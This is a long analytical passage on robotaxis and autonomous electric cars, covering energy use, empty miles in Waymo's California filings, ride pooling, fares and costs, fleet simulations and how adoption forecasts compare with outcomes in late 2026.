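The calculation so far leaves out the energy used by the computers and sensors that do the driving. If they draw 1 kilowatt and the car averages 25 miles an hour, they use 0.04 kilowatt-hours a mile, about 13% of what an electric car needs to move. This is more than the 10% that smoother driving might save, so the car would use slightly more energy than one with a human driver even if nobody travelled any farther.

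The computers use power for as long as they are on, so they use the most energy per mile in slow traffic. They would add a third to the car's energy use at 10 miles an hour and about 5% at 65. The percentage is also higher in a small car. If a one- or two-person taxi needs 55% as much energy to move as an ordinary electric car, the same computers would add about 24%.

Onboard computing would add a modest amount of CO2 compared with what petrol cars emit. If all 2.8 trillion miles in Stephens and colleagues' baseline were autonomous, computing at 1 kilowatt per car would use 112 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That would produce 11 million tonnes of CO2 on a grid that emits 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 45 million tonnes on one that emits 400. Petrol cars that emit 330 grams a mile would produce more than 900 million tonnes over the same distance. Onboard computing could easily cancel the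 energy saved by smoother driving, but not the CO2 saved by replacing petrol.

### What cheap electric miles leave out

Extra travel by electric autonomous cars adds little carbon if the grid is clean. This reasoning supports the Rocky Mountain Institute's claim that emissions could fall even if travel doubled, but it leaves out several drawbacks of the extra travel.

Wadud and colleagues cite about 100 gigajoules as the energy needed to make and scrap a conventional car. If all that energy came from natural gas, it would cause about 5.6 tonnes of CO2, or 34 grams a mile over 165,000 miles. On the clean grid, driving an electric car causes only 30 grams a mile, and its battery adds to the manufacturing emissions.

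Extra travel does not always require building more private cars, because a car may rust before its mileage wears it out. Fleets do need more cars as travel increases, but each car may last far more than 165,000 miles. Automation could also avoid some manufacturing by preventing crashes. Wadud and colleagues calculated that preventing every write-off in the United States would save energy equal to at most 1.4% of annual road fuel.

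If Americans drove 60% more than a baseline of 2.8 trillion miles a year, electric cars would need about 500 billion kilowatt-hours a year for the extra miles. A grid's average carbon intensity can understate the resulting emissions, because power companies may meet new demand by burning more gas. At 100 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the extra driving would cause 0.05 gigatonnes of emissions a year, but at 400 grams, typical of a gas power station, it would cause 0.2. Fleets could reduce this by charging when wind and solar power are plentiful, if their cars are not busy then.

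More travel could worsen congestion even if the cars were electric, because electric cars take up as much road as petrol ones. In the Seattle model, the scenario with the largest increase in driving had people spending 17% more time in their vehicles, even though automation had increased road capacity by 30%. The effect on carbon is small, as Wadud and colleagues estimated that congestion would waste only about 4% of American road fuel by 2050. The lost time would matter more, particularly to people on buses in the same traffic. Wadud and colleagues recommend charging for road use, since fuel taxes restrain driving less as cars become more efficient.

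Harb and colleagues suggest limiting or discouraging empty trips, with allowances for older, disabled and poorer people. This could remove up to nearly half of the extra driving they measured. The reduction would be smaller if people responded by driving themselves or parking nearby.

Trips by public transport fell by about 70% during the chauffeur weeks. A similar fall across the United States would have a limited effect on carbon emissions. Stephens and colleagues calculated that car mileage would rise by only 2% if every transit passenger in the country switched to a car and travelled alone. The effect would be larger in countries where more people take buses and trains. But American transit agencies that lost most of their passengers would probably cut services, leaving people who could not afford an autonomous car or a robotaxi with fewer ways to travel.

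## Do real robotaxi fleets run as the models assumed?

Robotaxi fleets so far don't run as the models assumed. The largest savings estimates assume that robotaxis seldom drive empty, that strangers ride together and that a ride costs between $0.30 and $1.00 a mile. In California, where robotaxi companies have to file records, Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo carries one party at a time, and it seems to charge more than Uber. Some of this may improve as fleets grow, but three years of records contain little evidence that growth alone will remove the empty miles.

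### The simulated fleets

Much of the confidence in small shared fleets comes from simulations of real cities. In the International Transport Forum's *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015), Luis Martínez and his colleagues simulated a weekday in Lisbon. They assigned all car and bus trips to shared self-driving cars, keeping the same starting points, destinations and times. With the metro still running, 21,120 shared cars could replace the city's 203,000 cars, a fleet 10.4% of the size. Member companies of the Forum's Corporate Partnership Board funded the study, and Michelin and Nissan took part.

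The famous 10% is a share of cars, not of traffic. The distance driven rose in every version of the simulation:

| Who serves the car and bus trips | Cars needed, compared with today | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled cars, with the metro | 10.4% | +6% |
| Pooled cars, without the metro | 12.8% | +22% |
| Cars for one passenger at a time, with the metro | 16.8% | +44% |
| Cars for one passenger at a time, without the metro | 22.8% | +89% |

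Driving rises even in the best case because the shared cars also replace the buses, make detours and travel empty between passengers. With the metro running, a fleet that doesn't pool passengers needs 61% more cars and drives 36% farther than one that does.

The Lisbon result requires several things of passengers:

- Nobody drives a private car, and nobody takes a bus.
- People walk or cycle any trip of less than a kilometre. They take the metro if there is a station near both ends and they need to change trains no more than once.
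- Everyone else waits up to five minutes for a car and shares it with as many as seven others.
- Passengers accept a journey up to 20% longer than the direct one, with a limit of ten extra minutes.

The delays are small. Martínez and his colleagues calculated that drivers who switched to pooled cars would spend 8% longer on a journey than they do now, counting the three minutes they spend finding a parking space, and that many bus passengers would save time. Raising the maximum wait from five minutes to ten would gain little, because it would cut the fleet by 11% but the driving by only 3%. It would be harder to get the whole city to agree to the switch, which the simulation doesn't let anyone refuse.

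The best-known New York study also assumes that people will share rides, but it involves fewer of them. In *On-demand high-capacity ride-sharing via dynamic trip-vehicle assignment*, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017) found that 3,000 four-seat cars or 2,000 ten-seat vehicles could serve 98% of taxi demand in the city, which has over 13,000 taxis. Passengers would wait 2.8 minutes on average and arrive 3.5 minutes later than on a direct trip, but they would have to share with up to three strangers, or up to nine in the larger vehicles. These passengers already take taxis, so the study can't show whether people who drive would give up their cars.

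The New York result also depends on Manhattan, where about 90% of taxi pickups occur and the next passenger is rarely far away. *Economic and environmental benefits of automated electric vehicle ride-hailing services* covers all five boroughs and estimates that automation could shrink the fleet from 13,437 taxis to 8,100, a cut of 40%. Its researchers thought an earlier study's estimate of 4,627 taxis was too optimistic for the city as a whole.

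In 2016 the Forum followed up its Lisbon study with one on shared taxis and minibuses. According to ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, the Forum found that emissions would fall by a third "even without any new technology". The saving comes from putting more people in each vehicle.

### How many miles are empty?

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates paid rides in the state, and its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* sets out what robotaxi companies must file, including miles driven and the number of people on each trip. Waymo redacts much of its data as confidential, a claim the CPUC is still reviewing, but the monthly totals are mostly public. These totals separate miles with no ride assigned, miles on the way to a pickup and miles with a passenger aboard.

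The shares below come from monthly totals compiled by the website Platform Aeronaut. The last row comes from Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

| Quarter | Miles driven | No ride assigned | On the way to a pickup | Passenger aboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 11.2 million | 38% | 12% | 50% |
| Spring 2025 | 13.7 million | 31% | 14% | 55% |
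| Summer 2025 | 17.0 million | 29% | 15% | 56% |
| Late 2025 | 24.7 million | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| Early 2026 | 26.4 million | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | 28.1 million | 26% | 15% | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | 33.3 million | 33% | 15% | 52% |

Waymo's service began with no passenger aboard for 64% of its miles in August 2023, according to Abdelhalim. That share had fallen to 41.1% by the spring of 2026, but it rose to 47.9% over the summer. Waymo drove about 5.2 million more miles that summer than in the previous quarter, and roughly 85% of the added miles were empty, while the number of rides fell by 3%.

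Hubbard suggests three possible causes of the increase in the empty share. Waymo kept adding cars while demand was weak in July and August. It may have been moving cars to prepare for new areas. Its cars may also have been poorly distributed for a while after it returned to freeways at the end of July, following a break of more than two months. Preparing for new areas probably explains only part of the increase, because the CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's expansion on 14 August, halfway through the quarter. If weak demand was the main cause, the empty share should have fallen in September, when rides reached a record 1.53 million.

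Most of the increase came from miles driven with no ride assigned, which Waymo can partly control. A car that parks while it waits uses less energy than one that cruises, but it may be farther from the next passenger. Waymo's cars already stand still for much of their waiting time. In December 2025 they drove about 6.6 miles without a ride assigned for every hour of waiting between trips.

The effect on energy follows from a short formula:

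miles driven per passenger-carrying mile = 1 ÷ (1 − empty share)

1. At the 10% that the Rocky Mountain Institute assumed, a mile with a passenger takes 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 miles of driving.
2. At 47.9%, it takes 1 ÷ 0.521 = 1.92 miles.
3. 1.92 ÷ 1.11 = 1.73, so the energy used per passenger-carrying mile is about 73% higher.

For an electric car that uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile, this means 0.58 kilowatt-hours instead of 0.33. The change since the spring alone raised the figure by 13%, though the cars and software stayed the same.

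Other companies provide little data to compare with Waymo's. Amazon's Zoox drove 56.7% of its miles empty in June 2026, by Platform Aeronaut's count, but it gave only 13,386 rides that month. Tesla doesn't file reports with such figures because, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, its California rides run under the kind of permit a limousine company holds, which doesn't require them.

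Robotaxis run about as empty as the human-driven ride-hailing services they compete with, and far emptier than the fleets in the savings estimates. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that Uber and Lyft cars drive more than 40% of their miles without a paying passenger.

### Does anyone pool?

Uber and Lyft have tried for more than a decade to persuade strangers to share rides. Lyft launched shared rides in 2014, and Uber followed with Uber Pool. Both stopped during the pandemic. Uber suspended its service in March 2020 and revived it in June 2022 as UberX Share (Mass Transit, *Uber brings back shared rides as UberX Share*, 2022). Lyft ended its service in May 2023. "The problem with shared trips is that they take people out of their way," its chief executive, David Risher, told Fortune (2023). Two years later, Lyft was testing pooled rides again, this time from airports (Fortune, 2025).

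Airports suit pooling unusually well. In Human Transit's *Lyft*, the transport consultant Jarrett Walker gives the example of a hundred people queuing for taxis at midnight after a flight lands at a small airport. Many of them are going the same way at the same time, so they lose little by sharing. But Walker stopped using Lyft's shared rides. Lyft gave the same discount to the passenger it dropped off first, whose trip was no longer than usual, as to the one who had to sit through the detour. Drivers disliked the service too, partly because they had to deal with passengers who didn't get along, and a robotaxi has no driver to do that.

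Fortune puts the discount on Uber's pooled rides at up to 20%. Whether that is enough depends on the fare and the delay. Using the value of $7.50 an hour that Fulton and Compostella gave to a passenger's time, the lowest fare at which pooling pays is:

lowest fare = delay in hours × $7.50 ÷ 20%

A ride must cost at least $6.25 for the pooling discount to make up for the assumed ten-minute delay, or about $2.20 for the 3.5-minute delay in the New York simulation. Waymo's average ride in the summer of 2026 was 4.25 miles, which would cost $4.25 at $1.00 a mile. At that price, pooling would be worthwhile only if the matching worked about as well as it did in the simulation. At 30 cents a mile, the ride would cost $1.28 and the discount would be 26 cents, too little to make up for even the shorter delay.

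A charge for riding alone or a bigger discount might get more passengers to share rides than Uber's experience suggests. *Incentive-driven transition to high ride-sharing adoption* combines a model of passengers' decisions with data on more than 250 million ride-hailing requests in New York in 2019. In the model, a moderate increase in the financial incentive can make some groups of passengers switch abruptly from rarely sharing to sharing often. A denser city doesn't cause this switch by itself, because more requests make matches easier to find without making people more willing to share.

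No robotaxi company seems to run a large pooled service. The closest example is in Hamburg, where Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia began carrying passengers in self-driving ID Buzz vans in July 2026. *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026) reports that the rides are free and that safety operators are still aboard. Haberler's *Volkswagen'in Moia'sı Almanya'da Robotaksi Pilot Hizmetini Başlatıyor* (2026) adds that Moia started with five vehicles and takes bookings from registered residents. Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet* reports that the companies are now expanding their tests. Because the rides are free, the service can show whether people will accept detours and share a vehicle with strangers, but not how large a discount they would want for doing so.

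In California, Waymo passengers share a car only with people on the same booking. Trips averaged about 1.4 passengers through 2025. By Platform Aeronaut's totals, the average fell to 1.26 in early 2026 and then jumped to 1.58 in the spring. Nearly all of the jump came between March and April, so Waymo probably changed the way it counts passengers. In the summer, the cars had a passenger aboard for 52% of their miles. At 1.4 to 1.58 passengers per trip, that works out to 0.73 to 0.82 people per mile driven, close to the 0.75 of earlier years.

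Fulton and colleagues warned that ride-hailing does not help bring about their three-revolution scenario if most passengers travel alone. Abdelhalim cites research by the transport analyst Bruce Schaller, who thought automation was unlikely to make car users more willing to share.

### Fares and costs

Robotaxis are not yet cheap. State of This City's *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), a blog post, reports that Waymo's fares are 10–27% higher than those of Uber and Lyft, and its waits slightly longer. If an Uber costs $2 a mile, for example, a Waymo would cost $2.20 to $2.54, which is more than twice the top of the forecasters' range ($1.00) and at least seven times the bottom (30 cents).

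High fares don't prove high costs, though. A company with few cars and plenty of customers has no reason to undercut Uber, and some people will pay extra to ride without a driver. High fares also don't prove that Waymo makes money. Its parent company, Alphabet, lost $7.51 billion in 2025 on the business group that includes Waymo, according to Parameter. That loss covers other companies and years of development work, so we can't calculate a cost per ride from it.

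Some individual costs, such as the cost of self-driving equipment, are easier to estimate. EV Magazine's *Meet the Ojai* reports that Waymo's newest equipment has 13 cameras instead of 29 and a target cost of under $20,000 a vehicle. That would be much cheaper than earlier versions, but $20,000 is still more than seven times the $2,700 that Johnson and Walker expected by 2035.

Robotaxis also need help from remote staff. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 at which Waymo's remote staff assisted a car, or about 4 for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the spring, at 4.9 per 1,000 miles, so a car can need help with or without passengers. Waymo has told the CPUC that it can't always tell whether the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. The count is therefore better evidence of the staff's workload than of how often the software fails.

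The table adds up a few costs per passenger-carrying mile. It assumes that each car lasts 275,000 miles and costs $30,000, plus $20,000 for the equipment Waymo adds. It also assumes that electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, each remote stop takes $2.50 of staff time, and cleaning costs $10 every 20 rides. The equipment cost is Waymo's target, but the other prices are illustrations, not Waymo's figures.

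| Cost per passenger-carrying mile | 10% of miles empty | 47.9% of miles empty |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 12 cents | 21 cents |
| Self-driving equipment | 8 cents | 14 cents |
| Electricity | 7 cents | 12 cents |
| Remote assistance | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| Cleaning | 12 cents | 12 cents |
| **Total** | **40 cents** | **61 cents** |

The total is above 30 cents in both columns, even though it leaves out insurance, repairs, depots, finance, other staff and profit. If cleaning cost nothing, a fleet with 10% empty miles would still spend 28 cents, leaving 2 cents of the 30 for everything else. A dollar a mile looks possible on the same figures, particularly if empty miles fall.

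Remote assistance is a small cost in this calculation, at 2 cents, but that figure covers only the time staff spend helping cars. A company also has to pay them while they wait. If they spent a quarter of their shifts helping cars, the cost would rise to about 9 cents.

Cleaning costs are easy to overlook because private owners clean their cars themselves or skip it. Bösch and colleagues (2018) compared the costs of autonomous services in Switzerland and thought cleaning could be expensive enough to remove much of a shared fleet's advantage. They expected many people to keep a private car because each extra trip in it costs so little. Nunes and Hernandez (2020) studied San Francisco and also doubted that robotaxis would undercut private cars. They compared a ride with the cost of an older used car instead of a new one, and allowed for remote supervision and cars without passengers. Robotaxi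 fares and empty miles so far are closer to these sceptical estimates than to the 30-cent forecasts.

### What the ride replaces

A robotaxi trip reduces carbon emissions only if the passenger would otherwise have caused higher emissions. The Lisbon study assumes that every car and bus trip moves to the new fleet and that nobody makes extra trips. Without a robotaxi, real passengers might have driven, called an Uber, caught a bus, walked or stayed at home.

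Ride-hailing offers the best evidence, since people already use it much as they would use robotaxis. Clewlow and Mishra (2017), at the University of California, Davis, surveyed people in large American cities and found that a large share of ride-hailing trips replaced walking, cycling or public transport, or would not otherwise have been made. Ride-hailing users also took buses less often, though they took commuter trains slightly more. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American environmental group, estimated in 2020 that the average ride-hailing trip causes more CO2 than the trip it replaces, partly because of the miles driven without passengers.

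Most of the cars in those studies burned petrol, so the carbon result doesn't apply directly to electric robotaxis. The next table shows the change in emissions for each passenger-carrying mile in an electric robotaxi that drives 47.9% of its miles empty. As in the earlier comparisons, the petrol car emits 330 grams a mile and the electric car uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile. The table also assumes that a ride-hailing car drives 40% of its miles empty.

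| What the passenger would have done | Grid at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour | Grid at 100 grams per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Taken a petrol ride-hailing car | 320 grams less | 492 grams less |
| Driven a petrol car | 100 grams less | 272 grams less |
| Driven an electric car | 110 grams more | 28 grams more |
| Walked, stayed at home or taken a bus that runs anyway | 230 grams more | 58 grams more |

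The largest emissions saving comes from passengers who would otherwise take a petrol Uber. They are probably common among Waymo's early customers, since the two services compete for the same trips. The average saving per ride would shrink if robotaxis became cheap enough to attract bus passengers and people who now walk. If every passenger would otherwise have either driven a petrol car or caused no emissions, at least 70% of the miles must replace petrol driving for emissions to fall on the dirtier grid, compared with 17% on the cleaner one.

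Martínez and his colleagues suggested that a shared self-driving fleet could replace traditional public transport altogether in small and medium-sized cities. Many passengers would benefit if fares were low and passengers shared cars, but at Waymo's present fares most people who depend on the bus would be worse off.

### What a young fleet can show

Supporters of robotaxis can reasonably object that Waymo's service is still small, and that cars in a larger fleet should be closer to their next customers and so drive fewer empty miles. There is some evidence for this. Abdelhalim found that empty miles per ride fell from about 5.1 in August 2023 to 2.8 at the end of 2025, and that the average wait between rides shortened to about 18 minutes.

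But most of that improvement came in the first few months. By Platform Aeronaut's totals, Waymo's cars drove 2.9 empty miles per ride in December 2023 and 2.8 in June 2026, although Waymo gave nearly 19 times as many rides in the later month. The distance to each pickup also hardly changed, going from 1.1 miles to 1.0. The empty share fell over that period mainly because the average ride grew from 2.7 miles to 3.9. At 2.8 empty miles per ride, rides would have to average 25 miles for the empty share to be 10%.

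Fleet size may still make a difference. Waymo moved into new and less crowded areas as it grew, which may have hidden an improvement in the older ones. Because Waymo redacts the number of trips in each census tract, outsiders can't follow the same neighbourhoods over time to separate the effect of a denser fleet from the effect of a wider service area.

A fleet that replaced private cars would also have to carry rush-hour commuters, and many of its cars would then drive back empty for the next load or stand idle until the evening. Waymo can still avoid this problem because it serves a small part of a city's travel and can leave some rush-hour trips to private cars. In Lisbon today, 3.3 times as many cars are on the move at 8 a.m. as at 3 p.m. With pooled robotaxis, Martínez and his colleagues still found a ratio of about 2.7.

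Prices are harder to judge from a small service. Mass production may make equipment cheaper, one remote worker may be able to look after more cars, and competition could force fares down. But no robotaxi service has offered rides at 50 cents a mile, so nobody has seen how many people would give up a car or stop taking the bus at that price.

In the Lisbon study's simulations closest to today's conditions, shared cars take only half of the car and bus trips. With pooling and the metro, the city would still need 78% of its present number of cars, and driving would rise by 30%. With neither, it would need 7% more cars, and driving would nearly double. Some of this increase occurs because the International Transport Forum removed the buses in these simulations too, so half of the bus trips that couldn't move to the metro had to go by private car. A city that kept its buses during the change could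 avoid that part of the extra traffic.

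## How far have the forecasts held by late 2026?

Most forecasts that put a date on autonomous driving were too early. Forecasts of market share have missed by far more than forecasts of launch dates. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities but make up about one in 56,000 vehicles on American roads. Electric cars have spread much faster than the same forecasters assumed in their baselines, while pooled rides have hardly recovered from the pandemic.

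### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 and will buy some of them with $5 billion of new debt. Waymo also hopes to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf). The interim target looks harder than the final one because Waymo would have to add about 400 cars a week for the last ten weeks of 2026, but only about 230 a week during 2027.

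*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) puts the number of cities Waymo served in early September at 14, after openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) also lists 14 service areas, or 15 if San José is counted separately. They total about 1,600 square miles, roughly the size of Rhode Island. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix have at least 2,600 of the 3,800 or more vehicles listed. Waymo plans to expand to another dozen American cities and ten other countries, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

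Herger's estimate of 4 million Waymo rides a month is probably too high. He starts from 1.4 million in the San Francisco area alone, which is close to Waymo's total for all of California. Stumpf's figure of over half a million paid rides a week, or about 2.2 million a month, is more plausible.

Tesla's robotaxi fleet has grown quickly. It started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, and *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 in early December 2026. Kothari warns that the 10 million miles may include some driven with a human supervisor, and Tesla's earlier mileage supports this suspicion. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and had passed 1 million by 3 September (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).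 To reach 10 million by 2 December without supervisors, its cars would have had to average about 690,000 miles a week, but their best week up to mid-October was 558,000.

That weekly figure comes from Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin in their best week in October, against a weekly average of 406,000 for Waymo's in the spring. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was comparing these two figures when he said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Nationwide, Waymo's cars were driving 3.9 million miles a week with no human driver, seven times as many as Tesla's.

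The Chinese companies have fleets of a similar size. Pony AI's stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), reports 2,768 robotaxis and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports more than 2,300 robotaxis, about 600 of them in the Middle East. WeRide also reports a total of 4,100 Level 4 vehicles, which includes buses and street sweepers.

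Baidu's fleet size has to be estimated from its mileage. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports that its service, Apollo Go, covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter and has reached 30 cities. If each car drove as far as one of Waymo's, about 13,000 miles a quarter, Baidu would need about 1,600 cars. Amazon's Zoox is far smaller. In June it provided about 1% as many rides in California as Waymo.

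| Company | Robotaxis | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 | October |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | 30 September |
| WeRide | over 2,300 | 31 October |
| Baidu | perhaps 1,600 | third quarter |
| Tesla | over 1,300 | early December |
| **Total** | **about 12,000** | |

The FHWA's totals of 298 million registered vehicles and 3.3 trillion miles a year turn the American figures into shares:

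1. Waymo and Tesla together have about 5,300 robotaxis, and 5,300 ÷ 298 million = 0.0018% of the fleet.
2. Waymo's cars drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter, a rate of 203 million a year. Tesla's best week would add 29 million a year.
3. 232 million ÷ 3.3 trillion = 0.007% of the miles, or about one mile in 14,000.

The mileage share is about four times the fleet share. Both rest on slightly generous assumptions about Tesla, since some of its cars may still carry a human monitor and the mileage share is extrapolated from its best week. China is at a similar point. Even if all of the three Chinese companies' robotaxis were in China, they would make up about 0.002% of the country's roughly 350 million cars.

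### The claims that have come due

The table includes the best-known company promises as well as the forecasts by Johnson and Walker at the Rocky Mountain Institute and by Fulton and colleagues in *Three Revolutions*.

| Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated ride services begin (Johnson and Walker) | 2018 | Two years late. Waymo charged for rides in Phoenix from December 2018, but with safety drivers. It opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020. |
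| American car ownership peaks (Johnson and Walker) | about 2020 | Wrong so far. Registered vehicles rose from 276 million in 2020 to 298 million in 2024. |
| Automated services take 3–10% of the US market (Johnson and Walker) | 2025 | Wrong. They still drive less than 0.01% of miles. |
| 85% of automated vehicles are electric (Johnson and Walker) | 2025 | Too low. Every commercial robotaxi runs on batteries. |
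| 5 million electric cars sold worldwide (Fulton and colleagues) | 2020 | One year late. Sales were about 3 million in 2020 and over 6 million in 2021. |
| Shared mobility becomes significant (Fulton and colleagues) | 2020 | Half right. Ride-hailing was common, but Uber and Lyft suspended pooled rides that March. |
| Large-scale production of driverless cars (Fulton and colleagues) | 2025 | Wrong. The world had about 8,000 robotaxis. |
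| General Motors runs driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Three years late, and the service closed in 2023. |
| Tesla has over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Wrong. It has about 1,300 six years later. |
| Ford mass-produces driverless cars for ride-hailing | 2021 | Abandoned in 2022. |
| Most Lyft rides are in autonomous cars | 2021 | Wrong. Nearly all still have a driver. |
| Jaguar builds up to 20,000 cars for Waymo | about 2022 | Wrong. Waymo now hopes to have 20,000 cars of all makes by the end of 2027. |

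Launches came one to three years later than forecast, which is respectable for a new technology. The market share forecasts were much further off. Johnson and Walker expected driverless cars to reach a 3% share by 2025 even if only a few warm states allowed them, and that is more than 400 times their share of mileage today.

The company promises have been the least accurate. When Musk made his in April 2019, Tesla had no robotaxis, and he was counting on a software update to turn customers' cars into taxis. Because those cars were already on the road, an update could in principle have produced a million robotaxis quickly, but the software was not ready.

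Johnson and Walker wrote only that car ownership *could* peak around 2020, but Americans were not giving up cars even gradually. The number of vehicles per person rose from about 0.83 to 0.88, so population growth alone does not explain the larger fleet.

### Three revolutions at three speeds

Fulton and colleagues treated electrification, automation and sharing as revolutions that would reinforce one another. So far, the three have developed largely independently.

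Worldwide sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, grew by almost 50% a year, from about 3 million in 2020 to some 20 million in 2025. They reached a quarter of the car market, far above the 1–2% in Fulton and colleagues' 2017 baseline. In the United States, electric cars make up only about a tenth of sales, and the federal government ended its $7,500 tax credit for buyers in September 2025.

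Autonomous vehicles are in use, but there are only about 12,000 of them. Ride pooling has declined in the United States since Uber and Lyft first offered it.

The differences make sense given what each change requires. A carmaker can sell an electric car to anyone who has somewhere to charge it, and the buyer can drive it on any road immediately. A robotaxi company has to prepare its service for each city separately, and it or a local partner has to pay for the vehicles. Pooling needs the least new technology, but passengers have to ride with strangers and accept detours in return for a small discount.

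Robotaxis arrived too late and in too small numbers to have caused the shift to electric cars, which weakens the Rocky Mountain Institute's argument that autonomous fleets would speed up electrification. Private buyers bought more than a thousand electric cars in 2025 for every robotaxi now in service. The robotaxis are all electric, as the institute expected.

### Why were the forecasts wrong?

The technology's late start explains very little of the forecast's error, most of which comes from the shape of the adoption curve. The S-curve through Johnson and Walker's figures gives a market share of 10% in 2025. Moving the whole curve two years later, to match the real launch, lowers that to about 5%, and moving it five years later lowers it to 1.6%. The curve would have to move by about 20 years to match today's share of 0.007%.

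Johnson and Walker based the shape of their adoption curve on UberX, whose drivers brought their own cars. After six years of public driverless service, Waymo had a fleet of 4,000 cars, which Uber could have matched by signing up 4,000 drivers.

**Rare situations.** Most driving is easy, and test cars handled that part well by the mid-2010s. The remaining difficulty is the wide variety of rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress falling off a lorry. Kothari recalls that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and about a year for the next 10 million. If something happens once in a million miles, Waymo's cars would have encountered it only about 20 times by then. Waymo's fleet now encounters it four times a week, while an average American car would take 90 years to encounter it once.

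Proving that the cars are safe takes even more driving. Americans die on the roads at a rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles. A company that wanted to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better would need:

3 ÷ (1.02 per 100 million miles) = about 294 million miles without a single death

By Lambert's figures, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost a fifth of them in the last three months. Companies can learn from minor crashes much sooner, so they can expand before reaching this total. But nobody could have had such evidence by 2018 or 2021. This explanation fits the timing of the missed forecasts better than any other, because it accounts for both the impressive early demonstrations and the long wait that followed.

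**Regulation and accidents.** In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

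One crash thus removed Waymo's largest American rival. But regulators did not shut down Waymo's service, and regulation cannot explain why so little happened in states that welcomed the technology. Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017, but Waymo did not open to the public in Austin until 2025. Light regulation does influence where companies operate once their cars work. Kothari notes that the vast majority of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions.

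By the early 2020s, companies had been developing self-driving cars for years with little to sell, and money ran short. Ford closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 and shifted its effort to driver assistance. That year, Pony.ai's chief executive told his staff that the main goal was to survive, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). Pony.ai turned to lorries for income, and robotaxis fell from 13.1% of its revenue in 2022 to 9.7% in 2024.

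Costs have since fallen considerably. The parts for Pony.ai's newest self-driving equipment cost 70% less than the previous set, and in Guangzhou and Shenzhen each car now earns more than it costs to run. That calculation excludes research, head office and the cost of starting in new cities. Pony.ai and WeRide both still lose money (东方财富网, *Robotaxi双子星三季报*, 2026). Cost probably slowed growth after 2020 more than it delayed the launch, since Waymo had a rich parent company and still didn't launch until 2020.

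Johnson and Walker based their market share forecast partly on surveys of what people in Austin said they would do. The answers may well have been too optimistic, but they can't have caused the miss, because there were too few robotaxis in 2025 to carry 3% of American travel, however keen passengers were. Surveys will matter more once companies have enough cars to meet demand. There was a hint of this in the summer of 2026, when Waymo added cars in California and the number of rides fell.

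Carmakers and technology companies had an interest in promising early dates, because a bold date attracts investors and engineers and carries little risk if rivals are promising the same. Kothari reports that one target in Musk's $1 trillion pay package is a million robotaxis in operation, so he still has such an interest. The companies in the table missed by more than the researchers did, which fits this explanation.

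Self-interest seems to explain why companies promised so much more than everyone else, but it does not explain why outsiders believed that a working prototype was close to a product. IEEE's members and the researchers at UC Davis had much less to gain, and their forecasts were also too early. The engineers who answered Underwood's survey mostly worked in the car industry, yet they expected driverless taxis to take at least 15 years.

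### The forecasters who did better

Predictions only that driverless vehicles would be available have been quite accurate. Most of the social media followers IEEE surveyed in 2015 expected this by 2025, and by then anyone in Phoenix or San Francisco could order a ride in one.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and once directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, defined his terms more carefully. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions on his blog, and he has scored them every New Year since. Most predict that something will not happen before a given year.

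| Brooks's prediction for the United States | No earlier than | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | 2021 | Roughly right. Cruise began charging for night-time rides in San Francisco in 2022. |
| Similar services in 10 major cities | 2025 | Right. Waymo passed 10 in 2026. |
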